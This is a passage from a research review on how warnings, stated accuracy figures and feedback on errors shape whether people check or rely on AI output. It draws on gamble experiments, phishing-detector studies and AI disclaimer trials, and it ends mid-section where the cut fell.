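Plonsky and colleagues' explanation is that people choose what worked best in the most similar past situations, and judge similarity partly by the latest run of outcomes. By this account, a recent loss makes people more willing to gamble because it leaves them fewer similar situations to draw on. Erev and Marx give the example of someone who has reached round 64 of the 10% gamble and looks for earlier moments that followed the same three outcomes. If the last three were all gains, there are about 44 such moments, enough to include several losses, and the chance that the gamble looks better than not taking it is 49.5%. If one of the last three was a loss, there are fewer than five such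 moments. Most samples that small contain no further loss, so the chance rises to about 60%.

This accounts for the dip but not for the later peak, because someone who looks at only three outcomes treats every longer run of gains alike. Plonsky and colleagues found that the effect was wavier than rules of this kind predict, and added an occasional response to trends. The rule also implies that people should be bolder in the very next round, but Barron and Yechiam's students were more careful then. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, add a separate tendency to change course after a surprise. With these additions the account fits the data well but is no longer very simple.

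Szollosi and colleagues found the same wave in people's probability estimates as in their choices, which supports the idea that people look for patterns. But in *Choice rates are independent from perceived patterns (when patterns are not obvious)*, Yechiam, Ashby and Konstantinidis (2020) found no significant wave in their data and attributed most of the variation in people's choices to preferences. Plonsky and Erev found that rare losses produce a wave only when people see the results of both options. An AI user who abandons the system after a mistake stops seeing its answers, so we should not expect the wave in that case.

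### A user who says "one time in twenty"

A user who knows the system is wrong 5% of the time is still better off checking. Whether and when the user actually checks depends on which explanation is right.

If the user recalls a random sample of one to nine past uses, as in Roth and colleagues' model, remembering one error is enough to make checking seem worthwhile. But on average, 78% of such samples contain no error, so the user would skip about four checks in five. This would remain true after thousands of uses, and the timing of the checks would not depend on when the last mistake occurred.

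If users simply go by the most recent outcomes, they would check most right after a mistake and gradually stop. If they go by similar past cases, they would briefly check more after a mistake, then check unusually little, and later check more again. They would also check more when a question resembles one the system got wrong before. The timing seen in the gambles is unlikely to carry over exactly, since those rounds were seconds apart.

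The 78% is probably too high for someone who knows the error rate. For the Israeli students' 1-in-10 gamble, the same model predicts that people would take the risk 61% of the time, but the students, who could consult the written odds throughout, took it only about a fifth of the time. A user who can state the error rate is in some ways closer to those students than to people who have only feedback. Such a user will probably check less than their stated belief warrants, but the gambles don't show by how much.

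Looking for patterns was a mistake in the experiments because the gambles had none, but AI errors do have patterns. Some questions are much harder for a system than others. Suppose that 80% of a user's questions are easy, with a 1% error rate, and the rest are hard, with a 21% error rate. The overall error rate is still 5%. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 2.5%, so a user who can tell easy questions from hard ones should skip the check on every easy one. This user would correctly say that the system errs "one time in twenty" and would also be right to leave four answers in five unchecked.

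Skipping checks is not in itself evidence of bias. The user may be good at telling which answers are safe, or may be bad at it and judge each new answer safe for no good reason. A user may also think an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and still not check it. The choice contradicts the belief only in this last case.

### What people say about checking AI

Surveys show that many people expect AI to make mistakes, but they don't show whether people act on that expectation. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. In 890 usable answers to an open question, 75% said they check its output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always check, and 24% said they rarely or never do.

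These figures are compatible with a split between belief and behavior but don't demonstrate one. Kelley and colleagues report the two answers separately, so the people who rarely check may be the ones who expect few mistakes. "Sometimes" could mean 1% of the time or 30%. Several respondents also had a sensible reason not to check, since they used AI only for unimportant things. Others gave answers closer to what we would expect from the gambles. One had checked at first but came to trust AI more after using it for a long time. Another called AI "usually pretty accurate" and hardly ever checked. All of these answers are self-reports, and people may check less than they say.

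Experiments on AI rarely measure both whether people expect errors and whether they act on that expectation. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies and distinguished skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong) from verification (checking it). They classified two of the studies as examining skepticism, six as examining verification, and none as examining both. Nearly all the studies measured reliance on the AI's answers, and researchers often inferred skepticism and verification from it.

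The prediction about the user who says "one time in twenty" therefore rests on studies of gambles and on Roth and colleagues' checking task. To test it, researchers would need to ask users how often the system is wrong and how likely the current answer is to be wrong, then record whether they check it. If researchers asked only the first question, they could not distinguish someone who ignores a risk they believe in from someone who has good reason to think this particular answer is safe.

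## What does a written warning do once people have used something safely?

Most people who use AI have both a disclaimer and their own experience to go on, and that experience may include few mistakes or none that they noticed. To predict what they will do, we need experiments that give the same people both a warning and a run of good results.

In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered a prominent warning on the label of cisapride, a prescription digestive drug. Use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, cite these figures as a sign that warnings do less for people who have already taken a risk without harm. But repeat users may have had good reason to continue, since the drug had presumably helped them. Barron and colleagues therefore ran experiments in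 which they randomly chose who got the warning early.

### The same warning before and after 50 safe choices

Students chose between two unmarked buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise lost $15. Before starting, half of the students read a warning that gave the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 and said they could not lose money any other way. The other half read it after 50 presses, with a note that it had been true from the beginning. By the 51st press, everyone had read the same warning and made 50 choices.

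| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Took the risk if warned at the start | Took the risk if warned after 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Chosen button only | 44% | 63% |
| 2 | 67 | Both buttons | 53% | 80% |
| 3 | 46 | Both buttons, with any loss revealed at the end | 46% | 71% |

*Choices 51 to 100.*

The difference in the first experiment could be due to chance, but the differences in the other two are clearer. In the first two experiments, the researchers left out the few people who had encountered the $15 loss. The third avoided this problem because nobody could see a loss until the task was over.

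Fifty safe presses are no reason to doubt the warning. If the chance of a loss is 1 in 1,000, about 95% of people who press the risky button 50 times will see no loss. Students who believed the warning should therefore have made the same choices no matter when they read it.

The students who were warned late may not have chosen badly. The risky button paid about 11.5 cents on average, more than the safe one. Barron and colleagues gave another 50 people complete written odds for both buttons, and only about a quarter chose the risky one. The researchers conclude that an early warning brings people closer to what they would want if fully informed. But people who read odds tend to overweight rare outcomes, so their choices may not show what they want either. In the checking example, by contrast, a user who disregards the warning and skips the check loses time on average.

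### Is the late warning weaker because of belief or habit?

The students who were warned late may have given the warning less weight or kept pressing the risky button out of habit. In the first experiment, they had pressed it 84% of the time before reading the warning.

To separate the two explanations, Barron and colleagues estimated how much each choice depended on the student's last five choices, then checked whether the groups still differed when their recent choices were the same. Immediately after the late warning, the habits students had formed before it accounted for about 80% of the difference between the groups. These habits faded quickly. Over all of the last 50 choices, they accounted for only 10% to 30% of the difference, and the researchers attribute the rest to the weight students gave the warning.

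Habit matters more than that split suggests, though. Among students with the same recent choices, those warned late were only about 7 percentage points more likely to take the risk. This small difference in how they responded to the warning grew to an average of 17 to 21 points, mainly because people tend to repeat their choices.

The experiments also don't show that the late group believed the warning less, because Barron and colleagues inferred how much weight students gave it from their choices and didn't ask them how likely they thought a loss was. A student could accept the 1-in-1,000 figure and still choose as if the loss would not happen, like the people in earlier experiments who overestimated the chance of a rare loss but took the risk anyway.

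In a fourth experiment, 60 people spent the first 50 rounds watching the results of both buttons, with no money at stake, before making 50 real choices. The timing of the warning no longer made a clear difference, and even people who read it first took the risk 77% of the time. Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning has an advantage only if people are making their own decisions when they get it. On this view, a user who reads a warning about an AI system's errors and then watches a colleague use the system successfully for a month gains little from having read the warning first.

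*Better early than never*, a set of three experiments with 1,037 people, gives some reason to doubt this. Descriptions had more influence when people read them before getting experience than when they read them afterwards. People who had read a description first were also not influenced by seeing the rare event while they sampled. Sampling is more active than watching, so the two studies' results may be compatible. But finding no effect among 60 people is weak evidence that timing doesn't matter for observers.

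### When a label contradicts what people have seen

A warning about a rare event usually conflicts with experience, because most people haven't encountered it. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, created stronger conflicts by putting false labels on gambles. Participants in the United States made 100 choices between a sure 2 points and a risky option, and saw the results of both after each choice. Some had no labels, some had accurate ones, and others had labels with the wrong probability for the risky option. The researchers told participants that the real frequency might differ from the label and to judge by the rewards they saw.

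| Risky option | Chance on the false label | Took the risk with no label | With an accurate label | With the false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 5 points | 20% | 85% | 94% | 70% |
| 20% chance of 5 points | 80% | 21% | 24% | 40% |
| 40% chance of 6 points | 80% | 48% | 57% | 72% |
| 40% chance of 4 points | 20% | 40% | 37% | 28% |

False labels moved choices in the expected direction, and some of the effect lasted. In the first row, people with the false label still took the risk only 80% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with 90% for people with no label. By then, they had seen 80 rounds, and the option had paid out in about four out of five of them.

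The false labels had no lasting effect when one option was much better than the other. For example, when the risky option had an 80% chance of 6 points, nearly everyone chose it by the end, whatever the label. A written error rate may likewise matter most to AI users who would do about equally well whether or not they checked.

Accurate labels changed behavior much less. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues' explanation is that an accurate label adds little to what people are already learning from feedback, so it can look useless in such an experiment even if everyone reads it. This is a better explanation than that of earlier researchers, who took a similar result to mean that people ignore descriptions once they have experience.

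*Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by the same group, found that descriptions help more when experience is hard to learn from. In one task, people drew cards from four decks, each with its own mix of gains and losses. Descriptions mattered little in simple tasks and most in moderately complex ones. They mattered less again in very complex tasks, because a full description became too long to be useful. An AI system's errors vary by subject and type of question, so a user may learn about them slowly. A short description of the main weak points could help more than a single average score or a long table of test results, although the researchers didn't test this with AI.

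### How much weight does each source get?

Shlomi (2014), in *Subjective integration of probabilistic information from experience and description*, measured the weights directly. In the first experiment, 162 students estimated the percentage of red chips in bags of red and blue ones. For each bag they drew one sample chip by chip and read a summary of another sample of the same size. If E is the percentage of red chips in the sample a student drew, D the percentage in the sample they read about, and R their estimate, the weight on experience, w, comes from:

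R = w × E + (1 − w) × D

The samples were the same size, so each should have received a weight of 0.5, but students gave experience an average weight of 0.60. Of the 162 students, 65 clearly favored experience and 19 clearly favored the description.

A weight of 0.60 on experience is a modest bias, but it would change the decision in the checking example. Suppose a user reads that a system is wrong 5% of the time and then sees no errors in ten uses. The user's estimate is now 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. This is below the 2.5% break-even point, so the user stops checking. Ten uses deserve far less weight than a rate measured on thousands of similar questions, though they may deserve more weight if the user's questions are unlike those in the test.

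Shlomi's students gave slightly more weight to whichever source came last, whereas in Barron and colleagues' experiments the early warning had more effect. Shlomi's result is weak evidence against an advantage for the earlier source, because order made no significant difference among answers that fell between the two percentages. The students were also estimating a percentage, so they had no risk-taking habit to overcome.

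### Does longer safe use always weaken a warning?

*What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2017) found that the amount of prior experience made no difference to how people responded to a warning label. The researchers had expected people with more experience to respond less. Labels that appeared briefly had a similar effect to labels that stayed on the screen, and the appearance of a warning could make people take more risks.

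The conflict with Barron and colleagues may come from what people had seen before the warning. Nobody in the 2008 analysis had experienced the $15 loss, so the warning was bad news. People who have already had losses often overestimate the chance of another, so exact odds may be good news to them. This could explain why a warning increased risk-taking, but it is a guess, because the 2017 report is a conference abstract without payoffs or choice rates.

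The conflict may also depend on how researchers measure a warning's effect. In the first 2008 experiment, the late warning cut risk-taking from 84% to about 63%, a drop that looks weak only when compared with the 44% rate in the group warned at the start. A researcher who measured the drop after the warning could find that experienced people responded as much as anyone, because they had been taking more risks to begin with.

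Feedback is a third possible explanation, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. In *Timing of descriptions shapes experience-based risky choice* (2020), Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey reported three experiments in which descriptions had less effect after long experience, as in the 2008 study. When people could also see what the other option would have paid, descriptions had more effect after longer experience. But Barron and colleagues showed people the results of both options in their second and third experiments and still found the early warning stronger.

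The difference in designs therefore explains only part of the disagreement. With partial feedback, a late description had less effect than an early one in both the 2008 and 2020 papers, though the 2008 difference was uncertain. With full feedback, their results conflict. Users who check every answer get something like full feedback, but they are already being careful. Users who accept answers unchecked get something closer to partial feedback, because they see only the consequences of accepting them, and the evidence favors warning these users early.

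### How an informative warning can backfire

In *Warning* (*Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, 2026), Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues explain how even a warning with new and useful information can increase the behavior it is meant to prevent. Their model assumes that a warning can draw attention to the behavior, that the behavior is usually rewarding (as texting while driving is), and that people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare bad outcomes.

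The model predicts that a warning will backfire at first if few people would otherwise have thought of the behavior. It also predicts that more people will take up the behavior as they gain experience, if it rarely causes a loss.

An invented example shows how the assumptions work together. Suppose an AI assistant can send emails without anyone reviewing them, but only 10% of a company's staff would think of using it this way. If 90% of those people do, 9% of the staff send unreviewed emails. The company then warns everyone that this is risky. Now 60% of the staff think of it, and the warning deters two-thirds of them, so 20% of the staff send unreviewed emails. The practice has more than doubled, even though the warning deterred most of the people who thought of it.

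Experience can then make things worse. Suppose 5% of the emails cause trouble and the staff can see how they turn out. In Roth and colleagues' model, people would recall no trouble 78% of the time. If the 60% of staff who have the idea in mind all choose this way, the share sending unreviewed emails rises to 0.60 × 0.78, or about 47%.

Erev and colleagues tested the predictions in three experiments. The first, on warnings about risky clicks, supported both. The other two extended the results to more complex tasks, with warnings about danger zones and misinformation.

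A general disclaimer about AI mistakes probably doesn't backfire in the way the first prediction describes. Users don't need a warning to think of accepting an answer, because that is the easiest thing to do with it. Warnings about unusual uses are more likely to backfire this way. For example, a notice telling users not to rely on a chatbot for drug doses might give some of them the idea of asking about doses. The second prediction applies to both kinds of warning, since each successful use rewards people for taking the risk.

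*Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* reports four studies of products such as cigarettes and artificial sweeteners. A side-effect warning in an advertisement could make the product more appealing if time passed between the advertisement and the decision. The proposed reason is that, as time passes, people think less about the side effects and more about how trustworthy the message seemed. An AI company's frank disclaimer might build trust in the same way, but this is speculation.

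### "Can make mistakes" gives no rate

The warning in the 2008 experiments gave the probability, size and only cause of a loss. The usual AI disclaimer gives none of these, so the laboratory finding that people overweight small stated probabilities doesn't apply to it directly. Someone who has had weeks of good answers will probably assume the error rate is low.

A vague disclaimer also can't conflict with experience the way the false labels did. A user who has seen no errors in 50 answers has some reason to doubt a stated error rate of 20%, but no reason to doubt that the system can make mistakes. They can believe the disclaimer and still not check anything. Such a disclaimer doesn't help users tell a good system from a bad one if companies show the same words whether their systems are wrong 1% or 20% of the time.

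Most people already know what the warning says. Respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues disliked phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct instructions, such as to double-check for accuracy. The researchers suggest that regular users may not need a reminder with every prompt, but beginners may need one more often. However, people's opinions of a warning don't show whether it makes them check.

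### Do AI disclaimers change what people do?

The most direct test used a warning familiar to ChatGPT users. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three case descriptions, each written to fit two possible diagnoses. After students chose a diagnosis, the researchers showed them an argument for the other one and said it came from ChatGPT. Half the students also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

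The warning made no significant difference to how the students used the advice. This is good evidence that this warning doesn't make people generally more resistant to an AI's opinion. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, so a student who switched was not necessarily following an error. An ideal warning would make people reject bad advice and keep good advice, but this experiment could not show whether the students did that.

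Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, came closer to measuring this. They had 400 people either answer logical reasoning questions from the LSAT (the US law school admission test) or estimate quantities in pictures, with advice from a language model. They compared three ways of reducing over-reliance: a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of uncertain words in the model's advice, and advice that implied the answer without stating it.

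These measures could reduce over-reliance, but they also tended to make people reject good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people both follow the model when it was right and reject its advice when it was wrong, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. This is the most encouraging result for a disclaimer, and it suggests that the null result among medical students may not hold for every task or wording.

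A warning can also change people's general opinion of AI without protecting them from a particular error. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which a message discrediting AI as a source reduced people's trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims written by AI. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only attitudes, such as *The Transparency Trap* (2026), which asked 52 mostly young and highly educated people to rate their trust in AI answers and the influence of disclaimers. The study didn't record whether anyone read the disclaimers or checked the answers.

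Warnings about where a system fails look more promising than reminders that it can fail. In a 2023 experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people read descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong. They became better at spotting errors and at deciding when to rely on the system across three types of task. Such descriptions can help even experienced users decide which answers to check. Users who have had only good answers may not otherwise know which ones to check, especially if they have asked only easy questions.

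Blanchard and colleagues' review does not list any of its 18 studies as varying how long people had used an AI safely before a warning appeared. The claim that AI disclaimers become less effective with safe use therefore still rests on experiments with buttons and small sums of money. If those results apply to AI, a company that discovers a weakness in its system after a year should expect a notice about it to affect new users more than existing ones, even though existing users may be the ones who have stopped checking the system's output.

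## Does feedback on errors change reliance on AI more than stated accuracy does?

The most direct comparison of stated reliability and feedback comes from experiments on phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or other sensitive information. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments in which people judged emails with help from an automated phishing detector. The experiments varied how reliable the detector was, whether people were told its reliability, whether they received feedback, and how difficult the task was.

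Feedback improved the calibration of both people's use of the detector and their reported trust in it. Stating the detector's reliability raised reported trust but did not clearly change people's decisions. That increase in trust was an improvement only if the detector was reliable enough to justify it.

Chen, Mishler and Hu (2021), in *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust*, ran a follow-up online with 510 people. Each person sorted 20 emails into phishing and legitimate ones, using recommendations from a detector that was right either 60% of the time (eight errors) or 90% of the time (two errors). The researchers again varied whether people read the exact reliability figure and whether they got immediate feedback.

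People sorted the emails more accurately when the detector was more reliable and when they received feedback. Seeing the reliability figure did not by itself change their accuracy, but the researchers recommend giving users both the figure and feedback when a detector is reliable.

### False alarms and misses

In the follow-up, each version of the detector made only one kind of mistake, either flagging legitimate emails as phishing (false alarms) or labeling phishing emails as legitimate (misses). People agreed less often with a detector that gave false alarms, and their reported trust showed a similar pattern. They agreed too often with a detector that was only 60% reliable and made only misses, but feedback reduced this overreliance.

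These two detectors are very different to work with, even though their overall reliability is the same. Suppose that half of the 20 emails are phishing. A 60% reliable detector whose only errors are misses catches two of the ten phishing emails. One whose only errors are false alarms catches all ten but also flags eight of the ten legitimate emails. Someone who has read "60% reliable" can't tell which detector they have, while someone who gets feedback will probably find out within a few emails. Chen and colleagues conclude that false alarms are preferable if an unreliable detector has to make one kind of mistake.

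People may agree with misses more readily than with false alarms because a good phishing email looks legitimate, so the AI's wrong label matches what they see. A false alarm on an ordinary email from a colleague is easier to dispute.

### Is this a description-experience gap?

In gambling research, the description-experience gap means that people give rare events more weight after description than after experience. Chen and colleagues argue that their 2018 results extend this gap to common events. They found that description and experience have different effects, but an experiment can show that feedback changes behavior more than a stated figure does without showing this difference in how people weight rare events.

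The feedback result for the miss-prone detector doesn't look much like the description-experience gap. Feedback made people more cautious about the detector, and that caution was warranted. At 60% reliability, the detector is wrong 40% of the time, twice the conventional limit for a rare event, so the gambling research offers no clear prediction for it.

The gap is more likely to appear with the 90% reliable detector, because a 10% error rate counts as rare. If the gap applied, people who had only read the figure would agree with the detector less often than people who had seen it make two mistakes in 20 emails. But the researchers varied the figure and the feedback to learn whether each made a difference, which doesn't measure how much weight people give to the same errors when they read about them and when they see them. People without feedback also had some experience with the detector,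 since they read every email alongside its label and could notice some of its mistakes.

Feedback also gives people much more information than an error rate does. Someone who finds out whether each email was phishing learns what phishing looks like and how good they are at spotting it. This knowledge could improve their decisions even if they weighted the detector's errors just as someone who had only read the error rate would.

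A proper test would tell one group an AI system's error rate and show another group a series of its answers, marked right or wrong, with errors at exactly that rate. Errors would have to be rare. Both groups would then decide whether to check further answers, without any more feedback. If the description-experience gap applies here, the group that read the rate would check more. No published experiment with AI appears to have made this comparison, so it is still unknown whether people overweight an AI's stated errors and underweight the ones they experience.

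### Stated accuracy can change behavior

Accuracy figures can affect more than what people say about a system, although the phishing experiments might suggest otherwise. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) shows this effect in an early and much larger experiment. In it, 1,994 people in the United States predicted whether participants in real speed dates wanted to see their partners again. For each of 40 dates, people made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their own.

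Some people read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of cases in an earlier test, and saw a reminder with each prediction. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with these accuracies. They chose dates for which all four models made the same predictions, so everyone saw identical advice and only what they were told about accuracy differed.

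The stated accuracy affected how often people switched to the model's prediction and how much they said they trusted it. After 20 dates, a screen showed people their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy still had an effect after that, but a smaller one. Paying people 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the accuracy shown on the screen. The stated figure still affected people's reliance and trust when the model had been right every time, but it had at most a very small effect when the model had been right only 55% of the time. A third experiment confirmed that the accuracy shown on the screen affected trust regardless of the figure people had read at the beginning.

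This is a sensible way to combine the two figures. A model that is right 90% of the time will get four or more of 20 predictions wrong in about 13% of batches, so a score of 80% on one batch is only weak evidence against the stated accuracy. It will get nine or more wrong, a score of 55% or lower, in fewer than one batch in 10,000. People who saw a score of 55% therefore had good reason to ignore a high stated accuracy, at least for cases like the ones they had seen.

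The experiment compared an accuracy figure from someone else's test with one from the user's own cases. It did not compare description with experience, because people got no feedback on individual predictions and saw the "observed accuracy" only as a percentage on a screen. By the definitions used in the gambling research, that percentage is a description, although it summarized cases they had just worked through, which probably made it more convincing.

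Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same speed-dating task in a later experiment, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. They varied the model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and a new factor, the confidence score attached to each prediction. Both kinds of accuracy affected how often people followed the model and how much they said they trusted it. Once people had seen the observed accuracy, it generally had the larger effect. The researchers warn that people may rely on it too much, given that it comes from a small number of predictions.

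The confidence scores, by contrast, changed how likely people thought the model's predictions were to be correct, but had no reliable effect on whether people followed those predictions. This resembles the gambling experiments in which people's estimates of a loss didn't match their choices. The result is a little discouraging, because a confidence score seems more useful to a user than an accuracy figure. It applies to the answer in front of them, while an accuracy figure is an average over all answers. However, a model's confidence can differ greatly from its accuracy, so people may have had reason to discount the scores.

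Stated accuracy also changes how people use numerical advice. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information in the Utilization*, compared advice from algorithms, human experts, and algorithms with human oversight. In such experiments, people make a judgment, receive advice and can then revise their answer, so researchers can measure how much they use the advice. People expected algorithms with human oversight to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. Explicit accuracy information did increase the use of advice from all three sources, and people used the more accurate sources more.

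### Why the same figure sometimes changes only trust

One possible reason for the different results is that an accuracy figure doesn't tell people what to do until they compare it with their own accuracy. Suppose that an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability r and the user does so with probability h, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the AI is:

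r(1 − h) ÷ [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)]

When the user and the AI disagree, the AI is more than 50% likely to be right whenever its accuracy, r, is higher than the user's, h. For a user who is right 70% of the time, the chance is 79% if the AI is 90% accurate and 39% if it is 60% accurate. This user should follow the first AI when they disagree and overrule the second. But a user who can only guess is right half the time and should follow either AI.

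The decision to follow the AI therefore changes only at the point where the AI becomes more accurate than the user, while trust can rise gradually. Suppose the 70% accurate user believes that the AI is 75% accurate and then reads that it is 90% accurate. They should trust it more, but they were already right to follow it, so they have no reason to act differently.

Yin and colleagues found some evidence that people make this comparison. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to trust the model more after the feedback screen if it had been more accurate than they were, except when it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. In that case, people may have resented that the model fell short of the stated figure, or concluded that the earlier test didn't apply to these cases.

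People may also find it easier to judge the emails for themselves. Anyone can check an email for a strange address or an odd request, but it is hard to guess from a profile and some ratings whether two strangers got on. People who have little idea of the answer have more reason to rely on the model's stated accuracy. The speed-dating experiment's repeated reminders and large number of participants would also have made an effect easier to find. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

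If this explanation is right, helping people understand an accuracy figure won't be enough to improve their decisions. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy. The analogies made the figure easier to understand, but better understanding didn't necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or perform better with it. Someone can understand that a system is right nine times in ten and still not know which of its answers are wrong.

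### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"?

Companies can state the same performance as a success rate or an error rate. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether the wording matters. They asked 175 university students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. The students first practiced with feedback, and most samples were easy.

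A simulated AI then recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten of them, the ones with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. One group of students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers had rounded to 20%.

| What students read | Followed the AI's wrong recommendations | Estimated the AI's error rate at |
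|---|---|---|
| 20% are wrong | 13% | 27% |
| 80% are correct | 20% | 35% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 22% |

*Averages for each group.*

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate protects people better than stating the success rate. The averages are consistent with this, but the evidence for a difference between the two wordings is weak. The only significant difference between groups was that students who read "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes than those who read nothing, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other in that half, but the study may have been too small to detect a difference, since each group had only 52 to 64 students.

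Earlier findings are mixed. Vicente and Matute cite Lacson and colleagues, who found in 2005 that people used a diagnostic aid differently depending on which of the two wordings they read. They also cite experiments by Kim and Song, in which reading either wording made people trust an AI less and accept fewer of its recommendations than reading nothing did. Those experiments found no difference between the two wordings.

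The better-supported finding is that an explicit error rate can help people resist wrong advice. It didn't seem to make them suspicious of everything the AI recommended, since students who read "20% wrong" did about as well as the others on the samples where the AI was right. This may be hard to repeat in everyday use, because the students could work out the right answer by looking at the sample, while a user who asks an AI about tax law usually can't work out the answer themselves.

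The high estimate from the "80% correct" group is odd, since these students had read the answer. Some may have given the percentage of correct recommendations by mistake. If one student in four had answered 80% and the rest 20%, the average would be 35%.

This experiment is also the closest of these AI studies to the pattern in the gambles. The AI's errors were rare by the usual convention. Students who had only experience with the AI estimated its error rate fairly well but still followed more of its wrong recommendations than students who had also read the error rate. But every group used the AI, so the experiment compares experience alone with experience plus a description. The word "wrong" may simply have prompted students to examine each sample more carefully. Students who had only experience could also estimate the overall error rate well without expecting an error on the particular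 samples where the AI made one.

A general warning with no number was less dependable. It reduced these mistakes in a second experiment, but in a third it made no clear difference while people were using the AI. There, people followed the AI's wrong recommendations about one time in three with or without the warning, while people who worked without the AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong.

### Telling people where the AI fails

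A more specific description would tell users what kinds of cases an AI gets wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions with 225 people and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. One group worked alone, and another had help from a simulated AI that they believed to be 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI and also saw a note whenever a case was of a type that the AI often got wrong. From the note, they might learn that the AI was 20% accurate for that type, or that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

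Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 difficult ones, so its real accuracy was 73%. The stated 90% therefore misled everyone who had the AI, and the notes partly corrected it. Something similar can happen with real systems when a company's published test score is higher than the accuracy a user gets on their own questions.

People with the AI and the notes were more accurate than people working alone at spotting fake reviews and identifying birds. The likely improvement was between 6 and 22 percentage points for reviews and between 0 and 16 for birds. They showed no clear benefit on satellite images, where people already scored about 90% without help. The overall difference between the AI with notes and the AI without notes was not significant in any task, so the experiment doesn't show that the notes themselves raised accuracy overall.

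The clearest evidence for the notes comes from two woodpecker species that the AI tended to confuse. People could tell them apart reasonably well on their own, but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers without a note. With the note, they did as well as people who had no AI. The note helped people recognize when to rely on their own judgment, without teaching them anything new about woodpeckers.

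For the fake reviews, the notes made no significant difference on the cases they described. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to do instead, since it is hard to tell whether a short hotel review is genuine. But every review was either truthful or deceptive, so someone who reads that the AI is 20% accurate can expect to be right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of its answer. People without the AI were right only 56% of the time on this task. Following the AI on ordinary reviews and reversing its answer on the difficult ones would have given 26 right answers out of 30, compared with 22 for always following it.

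People apparently didn't think of reversing the AI's answer, or weren't willing to. A note that told them to reverse it might have worked better than one that gave only a percentage. For reviews and birds, people with the notes improved significantly over the 30 cases, so some may have needed practice before they could use the information.

The notes had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. This is the reverse of the 2018 phishing result, in which stated reliability raised trust without changing behavior. Researchers who only asked users how much they trusted the system would have missed that the woodpecker note changed behavior and the phishing figure didn't.

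Blanchard and colleagues' review says that what seems to be the same experiment found an improvement across all three types of task. The results are more mixed, and each group had only about 25 people for each task. The results support giving users specific descriptions when users can recognize the cases described and have a better answer available, but they don't show that a list of weaknesses helps in general.

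Wrong information about a particular case can also mislead people. Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, gave 489 people generic advice about phishing, perfect advice about each email, or realistic advice that was sometimes inaccurate. Advice about the specific email worked better than generic advice, but could make people worse at detecting phishing when it was inaccurate. The experiment tested advice about emails, not about an AI's reliability. Still, a company that warns users where its system fails should expect them to be less careful where it gives no warning, and it needs to be right about those cases too.

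### Showing people a medical AI's limitations

People can also learn about an AI's weaknesses before they start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 members of the UK public. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each shown with an AI's estimate of the likelihood of cancer, a reliability score for that estimate, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced it.

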